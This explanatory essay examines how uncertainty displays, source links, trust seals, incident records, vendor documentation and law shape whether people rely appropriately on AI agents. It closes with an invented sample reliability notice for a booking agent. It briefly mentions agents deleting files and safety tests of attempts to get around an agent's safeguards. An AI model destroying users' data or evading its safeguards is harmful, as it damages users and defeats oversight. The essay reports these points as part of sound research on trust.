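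In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more. Those who saw a score for each step did less checking of their own, such as searching the web or opening links. No display reliably helped people answer correctly.

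Word shading may mislead because it shows the probability the model gave each word, not the probability that the claim is true. If the model gives "large" and "big" similar probabilities, the display shades the word even though either would be right. The model may also give a high probability to every word of a false claim. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to test displays as they really are, so they didn't select answers with accurate uncertainty scores. More accurate scores might have worked better.

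Agents are even harder to check because they take many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface designed to make checking easier. Participants who correctly found an error did so faster with it, but participants overall were no better at judging whether the agent's output was right. They also became more confident, and their confidence rose most (by 0.85 standard deviations) when they accepted a wrong output. A display can therefore increase misplaced trust by making people feel that they have checked the agent's work.

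Links to sources have worked better. In another experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, sources made people rely less on wrong answers, but explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may just make it feel complete. For a booking agent, the best source is probably the hotel's own confirmation, which shows the date and price without relying on the agent's account.

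### Teaching people how models work

Companies and schools could also explain the technology in general. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos, each under five minutes. One explained how language models produce text by predicting the next word, another described useful tasks for them, and the third presented them as companions. In a follow-up experiment, 604 people watched one of the videos or none, then answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta.

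The videos made no significant difference to overall reliance. Every group gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. But people who had learned how models work agreed with 57% of the answers that contradicted themselves, compared with 62% across all groups.

Relying less on the contradictory answers didn't necessarily show better judgement, because half of them were right, and people were as likely to lose a right answer as to avoid a wrong one. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the video helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Being wary of contradictions would be useful if they are a sign of error in ordinary use. For example, a user might notice that an agent's summary gives Friday's date and the word "Saturday".

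### Seals and incident records

Most users can't run their own tests, so an outside body could test agents and give a seal to those that pass. The seal's value depends on what share of unreliable agents also get one. Suppose half of all agents are reliable. If the seal goes to 90% of the reliable agents and 30% of the unreliable ones, 75% of the agents that carry it are reliable. If it goes to 80% of the unreliable ones instead, only 53% are, which is barely better than choosing at random. Users rarely know these rates, so they have to judge the seal by the body that issues it.

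In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, mostly technology workers, about AI labels modelled on the EU's energy labels for appliances. Trust depended most on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer seemed, and the interviewees disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. Users who rely on a label may therefore be relying on the certifier's reputation instead of the vendor's.

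Fischer and colleagues also describe one earlier experiment in which trust labels increased users' trust in AI and another that found no evidence that they did. A seal should raise trust only in agents that deserve it, so more trust alone wouldn't prove that a seal works. To test a seal, researchers would need to put it on good and bad agents, then measure whether people relied more on the good ones.

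Published incident records don't depend on a certifier, but they can favor agents about which little is public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gathered public information on 30 widely used agents and found known incidents or security concerns for eight of them. One of these was Claude Code, the only agent with public information in all eight of the index's safety categories. Moonshot AI's agent had information in only one category and wasn't among the agents with known incidents. Someone choosing between the two by incidents alone would prefer Moonshot's agent, despite having far less safety information about it.

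An incident record would be more useful if it gave the number of tasks the agent had done, the kind of task that failed and what the vendor changed afterwards. No experiment seems to have tested whether people who read such a record rely on agents more appropriately. Research on publicised failures suggests that some readers would also distrust other companies' agents.

### When openness improves the company's image

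Disclosure can also backfire by raising people's trust in a company without teaching them much about its product. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) had 600 people in Singapore rate how much they trusted AI companies based on short descriptions. A company that gave "full explanations" of how its technology works scored 1.82 points higher than one that gave none. Following international standards instead of the company's own added 0.62 points. Technology that worked in a variety of complex conditions, rather than only in standard ones, added 0.14.

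Participants read that the company provided explanations but never saw any, and this was enough to raise their trust. A vendor might therefore gain more trust by announcing a transparency report than by halving its agent's errors. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of reliability, because the descriptions covered the range of conditions the technology could handle, not how often it failed. Telling participants that it failed on a third of its tasks would probably have affected their trust more.

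The wording of a seal may affect some kinds of trust and not others. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines and short stories about AI in cars that used either "trustworthy" or "reliable". People who read "trustworthy" thought the AI was more benevolent and easier to use, but had no more trust in its ability. A "trustworthy AI" seal could therefore improve people's view of a vendor's intentions even if the certifier had tested only the vendor's software.

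A vendor's marketing can also cancel out its own warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a company posting a disclaimer is usually also promoting the product as reliable, which encourages people to treat its output as already checked. The general videos made by Chen and colleagues also had a mild promotional effect. In their first experiment, people who watched a video on how language models work felt more positive about the models than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7). The video contained no evidence about how often any model is right, although understanding a technology better is a good reason to feel more at ease with it.

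### What vendors publish and what users see

Staufer and colleagues looked for documentation published by the end of 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, which are documents describing a system's risks and test results. Developers had published capability test scores for nine agents, but often without equivalent safety information.

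Vendors may have run tests that they didn't publish, and some have since published more, such as the auto mode results that Anthropic reported in August 2026. Those results describe how well one safeguard works on one kind of failure, so they are more useful than a general promise of safety. But Claude Code users who haven't read Anthropic's article won't know about them.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft published the most extensive safety reporting. A famous name is therefore some evidence that a user can find documentation, though it is weak evidence that the agent works. But the documents mostly don't measure how reliably the agent does everyday tasks. The system card for ChatGPT Agent, for example, covers subjects such as made-up facts, attempts to get around the agent's safeguards and help with dangerous weapons. These tests matter a great deal to society, but a traveller can't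 use them to estimate how often the agent books the wrong room.

Public information was also scarce for agents that act with little supervision. Staufer and colleagues found none for 60% of the safety categories of agents that control a web browser, compared with 44% for chat products. Perplexity's Comet browser, for instance, gave users little opportunity to step in while it carried out tasks, and the researchers found no safety tests of the agent itself and no outside testing.

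Business products often came with certificates instead. HubSpot's agents had certificates for data protection and security, and an outside firm had tested the system by trying to break into it, but HubSpot published neither the firm's methods nor its results. Such certificates don't show that an agent does its job well, since a secure system can still send an email to the wrong client, but a customer could easily take them as proof that it does.

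While working, ten of the 30 agents showed a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, and six showed a summary. These records can help an expert find out what went wrong. But like the checking interface, they can mislead people about reliability, because people can read a long list of plausible steps, feel more confident and miss the mistake.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, it requires companies that provide chatbots and other AI systems for direct use by the public to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI. The article doesn't prescribe a particular design or require vendors to publish how often their agents fail. The researchers modelled their plain label on this duty, and that label made no difference to persuasion. They suggest that lawmakers borrow from the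 EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but require advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they target people.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses consumer protection law against companies that make deceptive claims about AI. Blanchard and colleagues describe its campaign, Operation AI Comply, which began in September 2024. In one case, DoNotPay had marketed a chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer. The FTC's final order of January 2025 included a $193,000 penalty. In another case, Evolv's AI security scanner had failed to detect handguns, and the company had removed negative findings from a report it had commissioned. Evolv settled in late 2024.

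These cases punish false or unsupported claims but don't create a general duty to publish failure rates. A vendor that advertises "99% accurate bookings" needs evidence, while a promise of "effortless travel" is much harder for regulators to disprove. The law may therefore discourage vendors from publishing the specific figures users need, unless a regulator requires every vendor to publish them.

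A warning also may not protect a company when its system makes a mistake. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on the site. If vendors have to pay for their agents' mistakes, they have a reason to reduce them whether or not customers read the warnings.

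### A sample notice

The agent and all the figures in the following notice are invented. Users would see the notice with the vendor's name, before handing over their first booking, because people who already rely on a name may give less attention to later information.

> In a test of 500 hotel bookings, Example Agent version 4.1 made 460 correctly and 40 wrongly. It flagged 25 of the wrong bookings and 25 of the correct ones as uncertain, and gave no sign of a problem with the other 15 wrong bookings. Northfield Testing ran the test on November 10, 2026, and published every result. The vendor paid for the test. Customers can compare the hotel's own confirmation with the dates and price they wanted before the free cancellation period ends.

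Users who see how many hotel bookings the agent got right can judge it on the task they are about to delegate. Without that figure, they might judge it by the vendor's search engine or by a famous proof. The figure can also reassure people who have read about agents deleting files and expect this one to fail half the time. Because it covers only hotel bookings, it is not evidence that the agent can reliably file taxes.

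The notice separates errors the agent flagged from errors it didn't, which corrects the assumption that unflagged bookings have no mistakes. It also has to include the correct bookings that the agent flagged, because otherwise users couldn't tell how seriously to take a flag.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Not flagged | 435 | 15 | 3% |
| All bookings | 460 | 40 | 8% |

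Users can use these shares to decide which bookings to check. Suppose a check takes a dollar's worth of the user's time and catches 90% of errors. If a mistake would cost $20, checking a flagged booking prevents an average loss of $9, while checking an unflagged one prevents a loss of only 60 cents, so only flagged bookings are worth checking. If a mistake would cost $500, checking an unflagged booking prevents an average loss of $15, so every booking is worth checking. A traveller who makes four bookings a year and checks only the flagged ones has about an 11% chance of at least one unnoticed mistake.

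A careful notice would mention the limits of these figures. With 15 unflagged errors in 500 bookings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 5%. Rare, serious losses are harder to measure, and even if the test bookings caused none, they could still happen as often as about once in 170 bookings. The test bookings must also resemble real ones, since an agent that manages single nights in large hotels may do worse with a family of five at a guesthouse. A $5 pricing error also counts the same as a missing room unless the notice lists them separately.

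Naming the tester lets users judge whether anyone had a reason to make the agent look good. Users could treat Northfield's name as another reputation cue, so it matters that the firm published every result and that the notice discloses who paid. If the vendor controlled the report, it could leave out the bad findings, as Evolv did.

The version number and date keep travellers from trusting a new product on the basis of old results. If the vendor replaces the model or the software around it, the figures describe an agent that the traveller can no longer use. The vendor should then test the new version before showing the notice again, or say that it has no figures yet.
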